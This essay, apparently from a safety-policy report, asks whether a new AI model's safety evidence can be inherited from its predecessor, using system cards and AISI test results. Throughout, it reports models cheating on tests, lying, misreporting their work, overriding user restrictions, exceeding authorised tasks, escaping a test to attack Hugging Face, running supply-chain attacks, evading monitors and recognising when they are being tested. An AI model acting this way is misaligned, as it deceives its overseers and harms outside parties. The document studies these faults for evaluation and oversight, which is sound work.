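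Repeating the tests that needed fewer resources was still worthwhile, because reusing the earlier content-safety results would have hidden a change. On an automated test of safety in several languages, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 5.4 percentage points worse than its predecessor. Google DeepMind manually reviewed the flagged losses and found that nearly all were either false alarms or not egregious.

OpenAI has often carried over an unfavourable rating. The *GPT-5.1* card kept GPT-5's High rating for biological and chemical risk. The *GPT-5.6 August Updates* rated new versions of two models High for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, the same ratings that the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) had given the July versions.

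A High rating leads to stronger safeguards, so keeping it is cautious even if the new model differs from the old one. But OpenAI also reused its July safeguards, and it needed evidence that they worked on the new versions to conclude that they would protect those versions equally well.

### Claude Fable 5.1 after Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how a developer can divide the evidence for a small update between new and earlier tests. The two products share one underlying model, but Fable 5.1 is for the public and Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards for approved users. Anthropic repeated a large share of the tests, including expert exercises on biological weapons, cyberattack tests and an automated search for misaligned behaviour, rather than treating the update as equivalent to the previous model.

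In the biological exercises, participants generally used an earlier version of the new model from which Anthropic had removed the safeguards. Anthropic thought some of the scientific weaknesses participants found might be more pronounced in that version than in the final one, which modestly reduced its confidence. Even new tests can therefore involve some borrowing, because experts may not test the version the public uses.

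Recent models had already beaten the best human scores on many of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills, so repeating the tests would have revealed little. Anthropic skipped them, but it did not argue that the old results still applied. It relied instead on its staff's experience with the model, a newer test based on real engineering problems, and measures of how fast its research was progressing.

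METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, also examined the model's research skills. It had access to the model for ten business days, while Samwald and colleagues suggest at least 20 for most evaluations. METR ran a few tests of its own but relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on what it knew about earlier models. It called its assessment preliminary and concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

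To assess the risk that Mythos 5.1 might act against its developer's intentions, Anthropic reused the main argument of a report it had published in August. It noted which of the report's claims the new model affected. One claim was that Anthropic's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. On one test of this ability, Mythos 5.1 succeeded 1.6 to 2.1 times as often as Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April.

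Anthropic kept the claim partly because it had introduced a stronger monitoring model. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 avoided detection in 13.9% of attempts when it reasoned before acting and in 22% when it did not. Mythos Preview avoided detection by the older monitor in 15% of attempts in both settings. The comparison supports Anthropic's conclusion only for attempts in which Mythos 5.1 reasoned first.

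Fable 5.1's public safeguards allowed Anthropic to reuse another model's results. On most interfaces, requests that the safeguards flag as risky cyber work go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The safeguards consistently flagged the tasks in Anthropic's cyber tests, so the company concluded that Fable 5.1 would perform almost exactly like Opus 4.8 and reported no separate results for Fable 5.1. This reasoning is sound for requests that the safeguards flag. Anthropic says that bypassing the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible. If a user does bypass them, the relevant evidence is the performance of Mythos 5.1, which has the strongest overall cyber skills of any model Anthropic has released.

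Anthropic also described its evidence about Mythos 5.1's alignment as somewhat weaker than the August evidence for Mythos 5, because its staff had used the new model less. It thought the overall conclusion still held because several other arguments supported it.

### No minimum amount of experience

None of the AI instruments above requires, as Appendix K does, that the candidate supply a significant portion of the service experience. The EU Code comes closest among the rules for general-purpose models because the new model needs its own benchmark scores, but a developer can obtain those before anyone uses the model. An FDA change control plan requires new tests of each change but no set period of use. SB 53 requires a report on a substantially modified model but sets no minimum amount of testing.

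The company documents give no minimum either. Anthropic says it may skip expensive studies for models that do not advance the frontier if the results are unlikely to change its assessment. It treats staff use as important evidence but does not say how much use a new model needs before release.

Developers need to monitor many responses to detect rare behaviour. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found Mythos 5.1 working around safety controls in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, which could mean one in 20,000 or one in a million. If a model does something harmful once in 100,000 responses, a developer needs to monitor about 300,000 responses for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Setting a minimum number of monitored responses would let developers judge whether a new model had been used enough to reveal such behaviour.

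A minimum would be much less useful for assessing the risk of deliberate misuse. Millions of ordinary conversations reveal little about whether a model could help a skilled attacker build a weapon, because hardly any users try. Expert tests provide better evidence of that risk, so the new model's share of the evidence would have to come from such tests.

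## Whether a new AI model behaves like the one it replaces

Developers who reuse an earlier model's results assume that the new model will behave much like the old one. They have to test this by comparing how the two models behave, because they cannot check which parts have changed, as an engineer comparing two engines can. Training adjusts billions of numbers together, and nobody can point to the ones that make a model honest.

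The earlier formula for a recorded failure rate, d × q × (1 − b) × r, also applies to a language model. Here d is how often users give the model an opportunity to do harm, q is the chance that the model acts on such an opportunity, b is the chance that safeguards then block the harm, and r is the chance that monitoring records a harm that wasn't blocked.

A developer can keep its training data, methods, safeguards and monitoring system when it replaces a model, but q, b and r can still change, since a retrained model may get past a safeguard that stopped the old one. The developer has even less control over d, which can change while the model stays the same. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) dates from 3 September, and on 29 September the company added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on the same model. An agent that works all day has more chances to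 do harm than a chatbot that answers a few questions.

### Faults that recur

Some kinds of misbehaviour have changed little from one version to the next. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often models cheated in cybersecurity tests where they had to find hidden strings of text in a simulated computer system without breaking the rules. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%). Its successors, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 11.4% and 12.6% of runs.

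If AISI ran each model 475 times, chance alone would produce differences at least this large about 45% of the time. GPT-5.4's rate would have been a roughly accurate estimate for either successor. The two Anthropic models in the comparison had lower rates, 9.1% and 7.8%, which suggests that a developer's methods affect this behaviour.

Three versions are too few to show how much the rate usually varies from one version to the next, and runs of the same task are not independent. AISI's hierarchical statistical framework, HiBayES, can account for this dependence, but it cannot make up for having too few versions, which was also the problem with small engine families.

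Capability scores also follow family patterns. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed about 100 public models and found that a few underlying measures explained most of the variation in their test scores. Model families differed mainly in how efficiently they turned computing power into capability. These findings help predict the next model's test scores, but not whether it will obey its instructions.

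OpenAI's recent models have also repeatedly shown the same two faults, overriding users' restrictions and lying. The blogger thezvi concluded in *GPT-5.6*, from OpenAI's own account of GPT-5.6 Sol, that the model overrode users' restrictions and had "a lying problem". OpenAI later found both faults in GPT-6.1 Astra, which it decided not to release. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. The faults recurred, but their rates rose and fell considerably, so a list of an old model's faults may be more useful for predicting its successor's behavior than the old failure rates.

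Traits can also pass between models without developers intending it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a "student" model on them. When the student had started from the same underlying model as the teacher, its chance of naming the owl as its favourite animal rose from 12% to over 60%. The trait generally did not pass to students that had started from a different model.

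This is evidence that dispositions can persist, particularly when a developer trains a new version on an older one's output. It is less reassuring as a reason to rely on the older model's record, because the new version could also acquire a fault that nobody had noticed in the older one.

### Updates with unintended effects

A small amount of further training can also change a model's behaviour on subjects unrelated to that training. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user, then asked it selected questions that had nothing to do with programming. About 20% of the time it gave harmful or hostile answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model gave none.

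In a comparison experiment, the training examples contained the same code, but the users asked for insecure code for a security class. The model trained on these examples did not develop the wider problem. A developer who compared only the code in the two training sets would have found no difference.

No company would deliberately release a model trained to write insecure code, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. In a more ordinary example, OpenAI's update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

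OpenAI later said that its automated tests and a small trial with users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model was slightly off. None of its release tests measured flattery. The company had combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and together they had weakened the signal that limited flattery. Earlier versions had been trained without that combination, so their record could not have shown its effect.

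More recently, OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes failing to report accurately what it had done, and it tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back.

Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* adds that the upgrade had corrected an earlier problem with "laziness". This improvement may be connected to the new faults, since training a model to persist with a task could also make it continue despite a restriction. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a trade-off but did not say that such training caused the faults.

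OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends). OpenAI also found that the new model was less resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training), and adjusted how readily the model refused high-risk requests.

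After GPT-6 Astra, the first attempted upgrade was worse and the next was similar, with some regressions. Two upgrades are too few to reliably estimate how often a new version is worse, but they make it hard to defend 95% confidence that OpenAI's next version won't be.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

The best-documented version change is from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, which did better than Sol on some tests and worse on others. The table compares the two models on tests by OpenAI, AISI and Apollo Research, which looks for deception in AI models.

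| What the model did | Tester | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked a planted target that was off limits | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Tried to get around a warning or an access restriction | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Followed improper instructions on a message board | OpenAI | 52% | 0% |
| Falsified data labels | Apollo | 36% | 0.17% |
| Caused an unintended outcome in office software, with its usual instructions | OpenAI | 8.0% | 3.0% |
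| Did something seriously objectionable in a simulated coding task | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |
| Completed a supply-chain attack | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |

Most of these tests put the models in unusually tempting or difficult situations, so the rates are much higher than in normal use. OpenAI ran the first two at maximum reasoning effort and without its usual safeguards.

Astra did better on every test except AISI's. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, an article on the forum LessWrong, points out that Astra's lead was enormous on tests aimed at particular faults but much smaller in realistic work. It argues that OpenAI trained away known faults one at a time without fixing their underlying cause.

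The article overstates the contrast by saying that minor misbehaviour in the coding simulation was almost exactly as common in both models. OpenAI reports it in 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol. OpenAI also says it built several of the tests after Astra's training had finished, and did not create training exercises with planted targets specifically to prepare the model for the test in the first row. It had penalised cheating in other tasks, so Astra's clean result on that test is some evidence that the effect of those penalties carried over to it.

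The way testers choose their cases could also explain part of the pattern. Suppose two models each fail in 1% of situations, but in mostly different ones. If testers build a test from the old model's failures, the old model will fail almost every time and the new one about 1% of the time. The new model will look nearly 100 times as safe, although both fail equally often in use. OpenAI's jailbreak test, for instance, uses prompts that attackers designed to defeat earlier models, and OpenAI warns that this lowers those models' scores.

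The coding simulation is a fairer comparison because OpenAI did not choose its tasks for their difficulty. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to the last step, and had each model complete that step. Another model simulated the computer system. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without permission or disabling a monitoring system, in 34 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol. A difference that large would arise by chance less than once in 1,000 comparisons.

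### The supply-chain attacks

AISI's test supports the opposite conclusion. In a supply-chain attack, someone hides malicious code in software that other programs depend on. In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Models had also attacked real open-source projects. AISI simulated this kind of situation, with a very hard cybersecurity problem and an internet connection that seemed to have been left on by accident.

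Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.5, the model before GPT-5.6 Sol, never completed one, although GPT-5.5 and Sol had cheated at almost the same rate in AISI's earlier tests. Two versions can therefore show similar rates of one kind of misconduct and very different rates of another that seems closely related.

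Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the older models, GPT-5.5 and Sol, never did. An automatic reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automatic. Testers who had studied only the older models would have had little reason to check how Astra responded to such a reply.

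The instructions affected the result more than the choice of model did. OpenAI's system card reports that AISI found 60 attacks in 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and two in 500 when they excluded it more explicitly. The rate differed 30-fold for one model, while Astra's 29.2% is less than five times Sol's rate. The 12% and the 29.2% may differ because AISI changed its scenarios or its way of counting. An attack rate measured under one set of instructions is a poor guide to either model's behaviour under another.

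AISI had also seen unauthorised actions against real organisations in its own cybersecurity tests, in ten of the 122 runs it reviewed. One was among the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other nine were apparently among the 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5. One run in 35 is too few to estimate a useful rate, but it shows that Sol's misconduct was not confined to simulations.

### Faults that require new abilities

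An older model may have a clean record only because it lacked the ability to cause harm that a more capable successor could cause. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into the network, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

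Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it was able to finish, and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended, but no passwords.

If Sol had failed all 12 runs, an assessor could have been 95% confident that its chance of success on each run was below about 22%. A model with a 22% chance would have less than a one in 10 million chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. Sol's failures were almost no guide to Astra, which OpenAI released less than two months later. Giving Sol's record a low weight would have made the assessor less sure that Astra would fail, but would not have shown what Astra could do.

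Capability does not rise evenly from one model to the next. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found large gains over GPT-5.6 Sol on easy, medium and hard cybersecurity challenges, but neither model solved any in the top category. An assessor could not have known in advance which of the old model's limits would still apply to the new one. After the Zero Energy results, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to treat any cyber-risk analysis from 2025 or earlier as out of date and, in effect, to give it no weight.

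Greater ability affects misuse as well as misconduct. Criminals who found Sol useless for breaking into a company may try again with Astra, so Sol's misuse record would understate both d and q.

### Tests that the model recognises

A model's test results are useful only if it behaves similarly outside tests. Newer models more often mention in their *chain of thought*, the reasoning they write before acting, that they may be in a test. In the coding simulation, Astra did so in 9.6% of tasks and Sol in 2.8%. Apollo found such remarks in 41.1% of its samples from Astra and 27.7% of those from GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of being aware that it might be in a test than GPT-6 Astra did.

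Suppose the old and new versions of a model both misbehave in 1% of situations they treat as real and never in situations they recognise as tests. If the old version recognises 3% of its tests, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.97%. If the new version recognises half of them, its measured rate is 0.5%. The new version would look almost twice as safe, even though both behave the same in real use.

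OpenAI checked whether test awareness explained the improvement by leaving out every coding task in which either model mentioned a test. Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, which makes that explanation less likely, but the check misses any awareness that the models did not put into words. Apollo, which had only three days for its tests, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment either way.

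Awareness of being tested can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. Astra often considered whether AISI's environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. If Astra attacked only when it correctly believed the environment was simulated, the 29.2% figure would exaggerate the danger outside the test. But AISI notes that models from other developers had wrongly described real systems as simulated before attacking them.

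The developer's monitoring system has a related weakness. OpenAI identified misbehaviour in the coding simulation by judging the chain of thought, but also found that Astra's chain of thought was less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. If the monitor caught 90% of serious misbehaviour by Sol but only 60% by Astra, the true rate would have fallen by 30%, not the measured 53%. If it caught less than about 42% of Astra's, the true rate would not have fallen at all.

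These detection rates are invented, and the true ones may be closer together. OpenAI thinks most highly destructive actions would be obvious to a monitor even without the chain of thought. It is more worried about subtle misconduct, such as deliberately doing badly on a test, where an honest mistake and sabotage can look the same. A developer can therefore keep the same monitor for a new model but has to remeasure how much the monitor catches.

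### The case for inheritance

Those who favour inheritance can point out that the same people usually build the new model, with similar data and methods, and have seen how the last version failed. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at similar rates, and GPT-6.2 Astra resembled GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. An assessor who ignored this evidence would start with a much worse estimate.

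Testers can also use earlier failures to decide what to test for. AISI's simulation revealed a serious fault in Astra because it was based on what other models had done. Help Net Security quotes AISI's conclusion that information from past incidents is "a valuable tool for assessing model behaviour".

Versions also change too quickly for each to build a long record. GPT-6 Astra arrived a little under two months after the GPT-5.6 models, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'*, and GPT-6.2 Astra followed 11 weeks later. If each release were judged only on its own record, nobody could learn about harms that take longer than the gap between releases to appear, such as the effects of talking to a chatbot every day for a year.

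### The case against it

A sceptic would reply that the short life of each version also weakens the predecessor's record. The older 737s had flown for years before Boeing cited them, but GPT-6 Astra had been on the market for only 11 weeks when its successor was released, so harms that are slow to appear would still be missing from its record. Combining the records of several versions would cover a longer period, but the early part would come from much less capable models.

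Developers also train new models to avoid the old ones' known faults. They should, but this makes a good result on an old test less informative about faults the test does not cover. AISI calls detecting new kinds of failure "an urgent and open technical question".

The strongest evidence against assuming that a new model behaves like the one it replaces is that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. GPT-6 Astra had done better than its predecessor on nearly all of OpenAI's alignment tests, so an assessor who applied those results to GPT-6.1 Astra would have approved a model that OpenAI thought unfit for release. The faults were familiar, so the earlier record was useful for choosing the tests but misleading about how the new model would do on them.

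The two sides would still agree about much of the record.

| Part of the old record | Someone who favours inheritance would keep | A sceptic would keep |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults, and tests based on them | All of it | All of it, along with a search for new faults |
| A finding that the model has a dangerous ability | All of it | All of it |
| A finding that it lacks a dangerous ability | The finding, if the new model is no more capable | Nothing |
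| Safeguards and monitoring | The systems and most of the evidence that they work | The systems only |
| Rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work | A discounted rate | Almost nothing |
| Rate of misuse | A discounted rate, if users and tools are similar | Nothing |

Both would apply unfavorable evidence about an old model to its replacement more readily than favorable evidence. This can make a new model look worse than it is, as Sol's 55.4% rate of attacking the planted target would have done for Astra. But that mistake means some extra testing for the developer, whereas wrongly applying favorable evidence could expose the public to a dangerous model.

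### One incident rate under different weights

They disagree mainly about the rate of misbehaviour in ordinary work. In OpenAI's coding simulation, for example, GPT-6 Astra had 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks, or 0.63 per 1,000, although these were simulated actions and not real incidents. Suppose a successor has completed only 1,000 such tasks, and its developer wants the true rate to be no higher than one per 1,000.

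The table uses the power prior with the same starting shape, 0.5. The weights in the middle rows come from the rough formula used for the engines, with the 34 flags counted as the old failures.

| Assessor's view of the two rates | Weight w | Old tasks counted | Probability of meeting the limit after no flags in 1,000 tasks | Probability after three flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 | 54,218 | 99.9% | Over 99% |
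| Probably within a factor of two | 0.19 | 10,300 | 93% | 70% |
| Probably within a factor of five | 0.042 | 2,300 | 85% | 24% |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 84% | 4% |

After no flags, every assessor would think the successor probably meets the limit. After three flags, nearly five times the old rate, the conclusion depends almost entirely on the weight given to the predecessor's record. An assessor who gave that record full weight would still be almost certain that the successor met the limit.

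The evidence supports giving the old model's results a low weight. The rate of serious flags fell by a factor of 2.1 from Sol to Astra, so allowing for only a twofold change looks too narrow for this measure. AISI's cheating rates hardly changed between versions, but AISI's supply-chain rate rose by a factor of 4.6. An assessor who allowed for a fivefold change would count the 54,218 tasks run on the old model as about 2,300 run on the new one.

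A developer would gain little from arguing over those 2,300 tasks, because it can rerun old tasks on the new model and measure the results. OpenAI replayed more than 54,000 tasks on Astra before releasing it and could do the same with a successor, whereas an engine maker cannot replay a million hours of flying on a new engine. The developer would also need to test the new model on work that people did not give the old one.
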